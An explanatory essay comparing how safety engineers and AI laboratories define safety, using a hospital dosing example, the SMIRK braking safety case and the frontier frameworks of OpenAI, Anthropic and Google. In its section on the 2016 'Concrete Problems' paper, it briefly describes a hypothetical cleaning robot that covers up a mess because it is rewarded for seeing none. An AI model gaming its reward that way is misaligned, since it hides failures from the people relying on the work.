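# What "safety" means to safety engineers and to AI laboratories

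## The two meanings of "safety"

Safety engineers and artificial intelligence (AI) companies mean different things by "safety". Engineers apply the word to a system in use. A bridge, an aircraft or a hospital pump is safe when the risk that it will kill or injure someone or damage something is low enough for the people responsible to accept. The companies that develop the largest AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly apply the word to the models themselves. When they report safety results for a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply), they cover whether it declines harmful requests, could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and does what its developers intend. The two meanings overlap, but engineers, AI researchers and governments disagree about how much, and about whether the difference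 matters.

Suppose a company builds a poetry app on a language model, and a hospital supplier uses the same model for a tool that reads a patient's record and suggests drug doses. Suppose the model misplaces a decimal point once in every 10,000 replies. This might produce an odd line of verse in the poetry app, but a hospital that asks for 500 doses a day would get one that is ten times too large or too small about every 20 days. If the pharmacists catch 19 of every 20 such errors, one reaches a patient roughly every 400 days.

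An engineer would not block the release of the poetry app because of the decimal error, but would still ask who uses the app and what else could go wrong. The engineer would reject the dose tool in its current form. It might become acceptable, with no change to the model, if the supplier added a simple program that blocks any dose above the maximum for that patient.

The laboratory that trained the model publishes one report on it, often called a "system card", for all users, whether they are poets or pharmacists. It does this because it may sell access to thousands of customers and cannot inspect what each of them builds. But a hospital that reads that the model did well on safety tests learns very little about whether the model gets drug doses right.

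### The engineering definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51 for the committees that write safety standards. Its three editions define safety in slightly different words, but the meaning stays the same. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) shortens this to "freedom from unacceptable risk", which means the same because the definition of risk already includes harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) changes it to "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a note in that edition makes "acceptable" and "tolerable" synonyms.

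The definition of harm changed more. In 1990 it covered physical injury and damage to health or property. The 1999 edition added damage to the environment, and the 2014 edition removed the word "physical" before "injury". That deletion makes it easier to count psychological injury as harm, which matters for products that hold conversations. But it is weak evidence of concept creep, the gradual broadening of what harm-related words mean, because the 2014 foreword does not list it among the main changes and damage to health arguably already included mental illness.

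The 1999 and 2014 editions define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the hospital example, only the hazardous event, the misplaced decimal point, has to do with the model. The exposure comes from the 500 doses a day, and the chance of avoiding the harm comes from the pharmacist, who may notice the error.

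Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. ISO/IEC explain what this implies most clearly in the 1990 edition, which separates evaluating a risk, "an empirical scientific activity", from judging safety, which means deciding whether the risk is acceptable and depends on the society concerned. A test can establish that a wrong dose reaches a patient every 400 days, but not that this rate is tolerable. Anyone who calls the tool safe has judged the rate tolerable, whether or not they say so.

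All three editions also recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because readers tend to take "safety" as a promise that no risk remains. In 2014 ISO/IEC added that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. The editions also set an order for reducing risk. Designers should first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. By this order, a warning at the bottom of the screen that the model can make mistakes is the weakest protection the hospital could have.

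The American military uses a definition that looks stricter. The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention risk, and no weapon could literally meet it, but the standard's procedure does account for risk. Engineers rate each hazard's severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and its probability, from frequent to improbable (generally less than one in a million), and a matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level. A designated official must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it.

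The same matrix can be used to rate the dose tool. If one in ten of the errors that reach patients is fatal, the hospital should expect a death about every eleven years. Death counts as catastrophic, and an event likely to happen at some time in a product's life counts as occasional. If the tool stays in service for a dozen years, a fatal error fits both categories, which the matrix rates as high risk. Making the death less probable can lower the rating to serious or medium but never to low. The only further step is to eliminate the hazard, and the Department of Defense does not accept training, warnings or protective equipment as ways to do that.

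British law limits risk by considering what it would take to reduce it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, expects employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of the operation weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under HSE's advice on cost-benefit analysis, employers should therefore implement each proposed measure unless its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits. A hospital supplier would struggle to justify leaving out a program that checks doses against a published maximum, since it might take only a few days to write. It is less clear that the test would require paying a second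 pharmacist to recheck all 500 doses every day.

These approaches differ in who sets the limit, whether society at large, a named official or ultimately a court, but in each of them someone other than the designer can ask to see the reasoning. Safety also depends on the setting. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the military definition beside one from an international software standard, which defines safety as an expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". The software definition cannot be applied unless those conditions are specified.

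### Losses and hazards

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has done much to adapt these ideas to software, and AI's critics rely heavily on her definitions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards that starts from losses. A loss involves something of value to the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system, who must agree on a list of losses before the analysis begins. The list usually includes death and injury, and may also include property damage, pollution, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a ruined reputation.

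The engineering sense of safety is broader than many people expect. A company can name offensive output as a loss, so this sense can include the kinds of harm that AI laboratories worry about. The method requires the company to write the loss down and say whose loss it is.

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a blade or a chemical. Leveson defines it more narrowly, and more usefully for software, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind, and they may have had no say in how close the plant is to a city, but they can control whether it releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. An aircraft in flight is not a hazard, even though it could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. Brake failure is a possible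 cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from it will tend to miss the other causes.

For the dose tool, one loss is the death or injury of a patient. A corresponding hazard is that the prescribing system issues an order above the safe maximum for that patient. The worst-case conditions are a tired nurse and no pharmacist on the night shift. The safety constraint is that the system must not issue such an order. "The model makes arithmetical errors" is a cause rather than a hazard.

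### A reliable part in an unsafe system

Safety engineers insist on considering the whole system because accidents can happen even when every part works. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) gives the example of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced brief false signals in the touchdown sensors. Engineers knew that such noise was normal. The software, as instructed, treated the signals as a landing and switched off the descent engines. According to Leveson and Thomas, the spacecraft was still 40 meters above the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had failed to consider how the two would interact.

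The same accident could happen in the hospital. A doctor prescribes 2 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms, so the correct dose is 140 milligrams. But the hospital's records hold weight in pounds, and the weight field has no unit label, so the model receives the number 154. It correctly multiplies this by two and recommends 308 milligrams, more than double the correct dose. Testing the model's multiplication would not reveal this hazard, because it lies in the connection between the model and the records.

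Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A machine that often breaks down can be safe if every breakdown leaves it in a harmless state. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she goes further and argues that software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behavior is dangerous, rather than by failing the way a valve does.

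Engineers do not all agree on how to measure risk. Guide 51 and the American military standard use probability and severity. Leveson defines risk by how strongly a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, because probabilities of failure assume random events, and mistakes in software requirements are not random. In one case from her handbook, a manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The case shows that a calculated probability can be badly wrong, but not that engineers can do without probabilities, and regulators still use them to compare risks. The AI dispute is therefore between two unsettled fields, although engineers on both sides of the argument about probability analyze the system around the software.

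### How the laboratory sense grew

The laboratories' usage has a different origin. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces one strand of it to cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control in machines and living things, and to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener warned that greater capability would bring the catastrophe of machines dominating people closer. For decades this was a worry about machines that did not exist. In the 2010s it became a research program in machine learning, as more researchers adopted the term "AI safety", which could cover both human extinction and self-driving car crashes.

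*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, set out much of the field's early agenda. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior caused by the poor design of an AI system. The running example was an office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because its objective mentioned only dirt, or cover up a mess instead of removing it because it was rewarded for seeing no mess. An engineer would recognize these as accidents in the ordinary sense, but the remedies would be less familiar, because the paper looked for them mostly in the robot's objective and training.

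Dobbe (2022) makes this his main objection in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that such work concentrates on the mathematical core of an AI system, such as its objective and its data, and pays too little attention to how people use the system and what surrounds it. His example is software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust the model's outputs until they pass a statistical test of fairness, but police officers who already patrol some neighborhoods more heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next model. Dobbe fairly describes where the effort went, but his criticism is less fair to the 2016 paper, which listed open problems in machine learning and was not about a particular product.

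Alignment became the usual name for the problem of objectives. It is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Some researchers who feared human extinction preferred the word because "AI safety" had become so broad; others later used "alignment" for the everyday work of making chatbots behave as intended. In both uses, alignment differs from safety in the engineering sense. The model that multiplied pounds by two was doing what everyone wanted, and the patient still received an overdose. A model with badly wrong goals might do no damage in a system where it could affect nothing.

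Chatbots widened the meaning of "safety" again. Once millions of people could type anything they liked to a model, developers had to decide what it should not produce: instructions for making explosives, sexual material involving children, encouragement to self-harm. They trained models to refuse, or decline to answer, requests for such material, and the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses became a common safety measurement. This measurement is easy to run and to compare across models, but it is of little use for judging a system in which nobody makes a forbidden request, such as the hospital's dose tool.

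AI laboratories call it misuse when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Engineers use the word for something milder. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behavior, including that of children and elderly people. A nurse who asks the dose tool about her dog is misusing it in the engineer's sense, and so is a doctor who stops checking its answers after a year without errors. Neither intends harm, so a filter for malicious requests would let both through. An engineer who reads that a laboratory has tested a model for misuse may well assume that it has studied people like these.

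Fear of catastrophe became prominent again as models grew more capable. Wang compares two American texts. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of 2022 treated safety much as engineers do, as keeping risk within an acceptable limit in normal operation, and counted discrimination among the harms. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, chiefly concerned models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that lets several communities work together without agreeing on what it means. Such a term may help a government that wants a broad coalition behind an executive order, but it is much less useful to a buyer deciding what a test result covers.

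Even AI developers can mean very different things by "safety". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to be "broadly safe", which chiefly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. A single fatal overdose falls far below OpenAI's threshold, and it is irrelevant to Anthropic's definition unless the model resisted correction. Both companies also address smaller harms, but under other headings, such as usage policies or helpfulness and ethics.

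### The two senses side by side

| | Safety (engineering sense) | Safety (laboratory sense) |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | A defined system in a defined setting, including its users and procedures | A model, often together with the filters its developer runs around it |
| Which harms count | Losses agreed beforehand: death, injury, damage to property or the environment, and others that stakeholders add | Harmful outputs, help with misuse, dangerous capabilities, and behavior that departs from what the developer intends |
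| Who sets the limit | Regulators, courts, standards committees or an official with authority to accept the risk | Mostly the developer, in its own policies |
| What counts as evidence | Hazard analysis, accident records, tests of protective measures, written reasons for accepting what risk remains | Refusal rates, benchmark scores, attempts by testers to provoke bad behavior, tests for dangerous abilities |

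The columns simplify actual practice. Some laboratories study how people use their products after release, and engineers do assess parts in isolation. Functional safety standards, which cover protective functions such as automatic braking, let a supplier assess a part using written assumptions about the vehicle. The engineering column is also not always the broader one. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event causing *unintentional* death, injury or damage, though it also counts environmental harm from planned events. Deliberately using a model to design a pathogen would fall outside that definition, but the laboratories have put a good deal of work into this danger.

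Results from one column can still be useful in the other. If a laboratory measured how often its model misplaces a decimal point, the hospital's engineers could include that figure in their analysis, along with the number of doses and the pharmacists' record of catching errors. It is harder for a laboratory to use the engineers' work, because a hazard analysis needs a system with a boundary and a list of losses, and a general-purpose model has neither.

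Critics charge that AI laboratories have adopted the word "safety" without the hazard analysis, agreed limits and outside scrutiny that gave it authority in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Some of them call this safety-washing, which means presenting something as safety, or as progress in safety, when it is not.

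## An automatic braking system under functional safety standards

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars that uses machine learning to recognize pedestrians. Swedish researchers and companies built it to work through a complete safety case for a product of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), along with the code and test images. They believe nobody had done this before for a machine-learning part of a driver assistance system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn readers never to use it in a real vehicle. Even so, the companies worried so much about liability that the group removed most traces of who had contributed what.

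SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates how soon the car would hit them. When that time falls below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If it finds one, a second network compares that part of the image with the training images and rejects the detection if it differs too much from them. If the detection also passes a few hand-written rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground, the car brakes at full power.

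### From hazards to numbers

The losses at stake are deaths and injuries. Borg and colleagues held a workshop on the hazards and settled on two. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when no pedestrian is in the way, which they call ghost braking. A missed pedestrian may well die, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. (By Leveson's definition a missed pedestrian is a cause, and the hazard is a car that bears down on someone without braking. Both descriptions lead to the same requirement.)

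The group then wrote one safety requirement for the whole system, that SMIRK must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This rules out both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. No recognition software can achieve this every time, so the engineers gave theirs numerical targets. Within 80 meters it must identify pedestrians with 93 percent accuracy and make false detections in at most 0.1 percent of images. Within 50 meters it may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians. It must place each pedestrian to within 50 centimeters and process at least ten images a second. In 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

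The braking system's 7 percent miss rate applies to single images, and at 70 kilometers per hour the car travels about two meters between images. If misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be less than two in a million. But misses are not independent. The same person in the same light tends to cause the same mistake, so the target for runs of images matters.

Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent target from an example in University of York guidance rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of deaths. They adapted most of the other targets from earlier research, then checked in tests that 93 percent was workable. An outside assessor could fairly ask why they didn't choose 95 percent.

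The engineers also set narrow limits on when and where SMIRK may operate, which the car industry calls an operational design domain. The car must be on a single-lane asphalt road through open countryside, with clear lane markings and no other traffic, at no more than 70 kilometers per hour. It must be daytime, with clear weather and the sun overhead, and the sensors must be clean. At most one pedestrian may be present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 kilometers per hour. Few real journeys meet these conditions. Borg and colleagues chose them to keep the work manageable, but the York method still required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

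### What the tests found

The simulator had eight human figures. The developers trained the network on three of them, all adults, and used two more for their own tests. Engineers from a partner company, who had not helped develop the network, tested it on the other three: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Their main results follow.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with filter |
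|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 80 m with a correct detection | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images within 50 m with a missed pedestrian | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row divides by all the images, including nearly 4 percent that show no pedestrian, so the network did better than it seems.

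On its own, the network made twice as many false detections as the limit allows, partly because it classified pyramids as people. The filter for unfamiliar objects solved this by rejecting every geometric shape in the test. But it also rejected people whom the network had correctly detected, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 meters rose from 165 to 2,927. About nine in ten of the extra misses involved the construction worker, according to the published breakdown by pedestrian type, presumably because he looked too little like the three adults in the training images. The overall figure still meets the 7 percent limit, so a reader who saw only the totals would not know that the filter had made the system worse at detecting construction workers.

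The last row contains a discrepancy. The requirement allows two or more misses in 1 percent of runs, but the engineers tested against a limit of 3 percent. SMIRK with its filter scored 2.3 percent, which meets the limit in the test report but not the one in the requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every target. The mismatch is probably a slip rather than a deliberate change, and outsiders can spot it only because the whole case is public.

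Some errors in the tests are harmless on the road. A detection counts as correct only if the box the network draws around a pedestrian and the true outline overlap by at least half their combined area. A box that covers only someone's head and shoulders may count as a false detection, although braking would be the right response. With the filter on, all the remaining false detections were of this kind.

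The engineers therefore tested the whole system as well. From 2,430 possible combinations of the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction with the car's speed and distance, they chose 25 scenarios that covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 meters away and ran toward a car traveling at 16 meters per second, which hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 meters per second before the impact. Both runs satisfy the requirement, which is only that SMIRK start emergency braking when a collision is imminent. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape, but that doesn't show it would ignore the dogs, plastic bags and shadows on a real road.

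### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the best-known general standard for protective functions. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) uses Guide 51's 1999 definition of safety and defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Automatic brakes therefore contribute to functional safety, while a fence that keeps people off a motorway contributes to safety only in the broader sense.

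The standard grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A higher level means a lower probability that the function will fail dangerously. The probabilities in this table come from a poster by PR electronics, an instrument maker, and the last column comes from the IEC.

| Level | Function needed rarely: probability of failure when needed | Function needed often or continuously: probability of dangerous failure per hour | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
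|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In IEC's example, a machine without protection would kill one person about every ten years, and a protective function cuts this risk by a factor of 80, to one death in 800 years. To achieve this, the function can fail at most once in every 80 times it is needed, or 1.25 percent of the time, which is SIL 1. If the regulator tolerated only one death in 5,000 years, the function would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which is SIL 2.

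Demonstrating such figures takes a lot of testing. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in 25 variants with small random changes. The engineers chose these runs to cover a list of conditions in a simulator, so they are not a random sample. If they were a random sample of real emergencies, they would support a failure probability below about 6 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is within SIL 1. SIL 2 would take about 300 runs without a failure, SIL 3 about 3,000 and SIL 4 about 30,000.

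The levels cover both random and systematic failures. Random failures occur as parts wear out, and engineers can estimate how often from past records. Systematic failures come from faults that are present from the start, such as a wrong specification or a software error, and occur whenever the right conditions arise. IEC cites a study of 34 control system incidents by the British regulator HSE, in which 44 percent of the primary causes lay in the specification and more than 60 percent were present before the equipment entered service. IEC 61508 therefore also contains requirements for how engineers specify, write, check and change software.

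A neural network's mistakes are systematic. The network does not wear out, and SMIRK's always produces the same output for the same image. Its failure probability describes how often the car encounters an image that the network gets wrong, so moving the car from a country lane to a building site changes the probability even if the software stays the same.

### Harm without a fault

The car industry has its own functional safety standard, ISO 26262. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, compare its definitions with those in later standards. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which means risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to society's moral concepts. The standard counts only harm to people. Engineers grade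 each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could still control it.

In ISO 26262, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behavior, which includes any departure from what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen point out that this implicitly assumes a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. SMIRK's filter shows the problem with this assumption, because it rejected the construction worker even though no hardware failed and the software ran as written.

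ISO 21448 uses the same definition of safety as ISO 26262 but covers hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or the technology isn't good enough, for example when a camera cannot make out a child at a distance. Engineers test the dangerous situations they know about, search for ones they don't, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but it leaves deliberate attacks, such as wearing a printed pattern to confuse the camera, to security engineers.

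UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, has a wider scope. Its definition of loss includes damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. It strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, because risks that are each acceptable alone may be unacceptable together. It also requires developers to keep measuring safety after release. Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe when its remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case. This gives a company considerable freedom to set its own limit, much as AI laboratories do, but the company must justify that limit in writing and address the standard's long lists of points to consider.

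### Standards for machine learning

These standards do not explain how to show that a neural network is good enough. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was an early attempt to address this. It describes risks and methods for three cases: AI inside a protective function, a conventional protective function around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing protective functions. SMIRK is an example of the first case, and the hospital's dose tool, with an ordinary program that blocks excessive doses, is an example of the second. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements.

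A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples part closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's record of that part. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope is unchanged from the original report, with specific detail on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

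ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, after Borg and colleagues had finished their work. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle parts that use AI, and covers how developers choose and check training data, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor the system in use. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

IEC 61508 is due for a third edition; the second came out in 2010. IEC (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the software part, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Machine learning does not appear by name in the list of changes to the software part.

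### Koopman's objection

Some safety engineers think their field's definitions of safety are too weak. In a June 2025 talk, *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asked his audience whether they would rather eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible. Chalk is non-toxic, but people don't want to eat it. In his view, the absence of unreasonable risk likewise means only that a vehicle is not dangerous enough for a recall.

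Koopman and Widen argue that a standard should state what it requires, because a company that wants to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading. They are answering the objection that this criticism of ISO 26262 is unfair, since society's moral concepts could cover almost anything.

Koopman and Widen take their examples mostly from driverless taxis. These taxis often stop where they are when they meet a situation they cannot handle. That lowers the risk of a crash, but it can also block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of interference, though Koopman and Widen acknowledge that none of the first 55 reports definitively led to an injury. In another case, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit the person anyway. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath.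 SMIRK's requirement would not cover pulling over, because the requirement ends with the decision to brake and SMIRK's limits exclude people lying on the road.

Koopman and Widen also ask who ensures that a vehicle stays within its limits. In SMIRK's case, the driver has to notice that the sun has set. The developers first gave the filter the whole camera image, and it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it couldn't pick out cones and cubes that way, so they narrowed its input to the area around each detected object. Relying on a driver to notice nightfall or fog wouldn't work in an empty car.

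Even careful testing may not find enough hazards. Suppose there are a million rare situations that a car would handle badly, and each comes up once in a billion miles. Together they would come up about once every thousand miles, and a developer who found and fixed a hundred of them would barely change that rate. Koopman and Widen therefore doubt the presumption in ISO 21448 that a vehicle can reach an acceptable level of risk before its first release.

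A fall in total deaths can hide a rise in deaths among one group. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves all road deaths but doubles those of pedestrians. If 100 people died each year before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die now, including 40 pedestrians. Pedestrians would have good reason to call the technology unsafe. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a vehicle must satisfy, of which a limit on total risk is only one. Others might concern traffic law or how the risk falls on different groups. Koopman told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International that once developers have met all the constraints, they can optimize whatever they like, including profit.

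The blocked fire engine and the sunset are good arguments because each identifies a way the vehicle could contribute to someone's death. Other examples broaden the meaning of "safety" further. Koopman and Widen count it as a safety problem that robotaxis may draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. That may be true, but no brake engineer can do anything about it, and a definition that includes it starts to cover transport policy. They admit that designers cannot assess every such effect in advance, and they suggest simple rules instead, such as pulling out of the lane when a fire engine approaches.

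*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) warns of the opposite mistake. If regulators treat safety as the absence of all risk, developers cannot know what the law requires, and in the worst case the technology never reaches the road. Both criticisms are compatible with a relative definition of safety, as long as someone states which risks and constraints count.

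### A model with no fixed use

SMIRK has two hazards because it can only brake. A language model produces text, and its hazards depend on what a person or a program does with that text. SMIRK's engineers could describe its conditions of use in half a page and cover every pair of those conditions with 25 scenarios. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list, because people are still finding new uses for it.

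A safety integrity level also belongs to a protective function, not to a part, so a "SIL 2 language model" would make no sense. The laboratories' capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, do apply to a model, but a customer can't use them to work out how often it will fail at a particular job. A steelmaker can certify its steel's strength without knowing which bridge the steel will end up in, because the strength is much the same in every bridge. A model's error rate, however, varies with the questions, language and records it receives, just as SMIRK's varied with the pedestrian's clothes.

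A laboratory could still write down assumptions about use, as suppliers of car parts do. It might state that it has tested a model on adult drug doses in English, with weights in kilograms, and that the customer must check every dose against a maximum. This could work for one industry, but writing assumptions for thousands of customers would be an enormous task, and the laboratory would have to revisit them with every new version. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a convincing safety case for a general-purpose model.

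The other option is to put a conventional protective function around the model, as in the second case in TR 5469. Engineers would then assess the program that blocks excessive doses and would not rely on the model at all. They would still have to examine the whole system, because the program might calculate each patient's maximum dose from the same record that confuses pounds with kilograms. It would then set the limit at more than twice the correct value and allow the overdose. With a separate source for the patient's weight, the arrangement could be very safe. It would not work for open-ended conversation, because no simple program can recognize a harmful reply as reliably as it can recognize an excessive dose. Engineers would instead have to show that the model itself is safe.

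## The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Developers cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, but they can test it for abilities that would be dangerous if misused. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which of these abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA.

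Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting it in August. The company still used the framework in November, when it rated a new model "Critical", the highest level.

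### Which harms count

OpenAI's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives no figure but reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. One of its thresholds concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Google distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" harm, a lower tier that it added in April 2026, but its glossary defines neither word.

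When Anthropic says that a model poses little catastrophic risk, it is not claiming that the model is unlikely to kill anyone. An engineer used to the American military standard, which counts a single death as catastrophic, might read it that way.

The companies also set thresholds for different abilities.

| Dangerous ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to make chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes, two thresholds | Yes, along with nuclear and radiological weapons |
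| Helping with or carrying out cyberattacks | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | Not since April 2025 | No | Yes, marked as exploratory |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undermining human control | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes, in the lower tier |

A model could therefore become an expert hacker without crossing any threshold that Anthropic has set for hacking. Anthropic and Google say they have other policies to deal with the risks their frameworks leave out.

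### From test to decision

Google assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, apart from some small releases to trusted testers. It gives the model extra tools and computing time during these assessments, because attackers might do the same. It also sets an alert level slightly below each critical level, so that a later version does not reach the critical level between assessments. When a model reaches a critical level, Google considers how to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run them without safeguards. Google also estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and supports the estimate with a safety case. A governance body within the company must accept the remaining risk before release.

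If a model reaches none of the levels, Google considers its risk acceptable for the purposes of the framework. The model behind the hospital's dose tool could pass this way even if it misplaces decimal points.

OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. At "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

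Anthropic used to specify more in advance. Its 2023 policy called for a safety margin based on scaling the model up sixfold, but a year later the company admitted that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It has also stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models will need, and instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it sets out its argument about how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Safety engineers also rely on written arguments, since a fixed checklist can miss new hazards. But someone has to judge whether an argument is good enough, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

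### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

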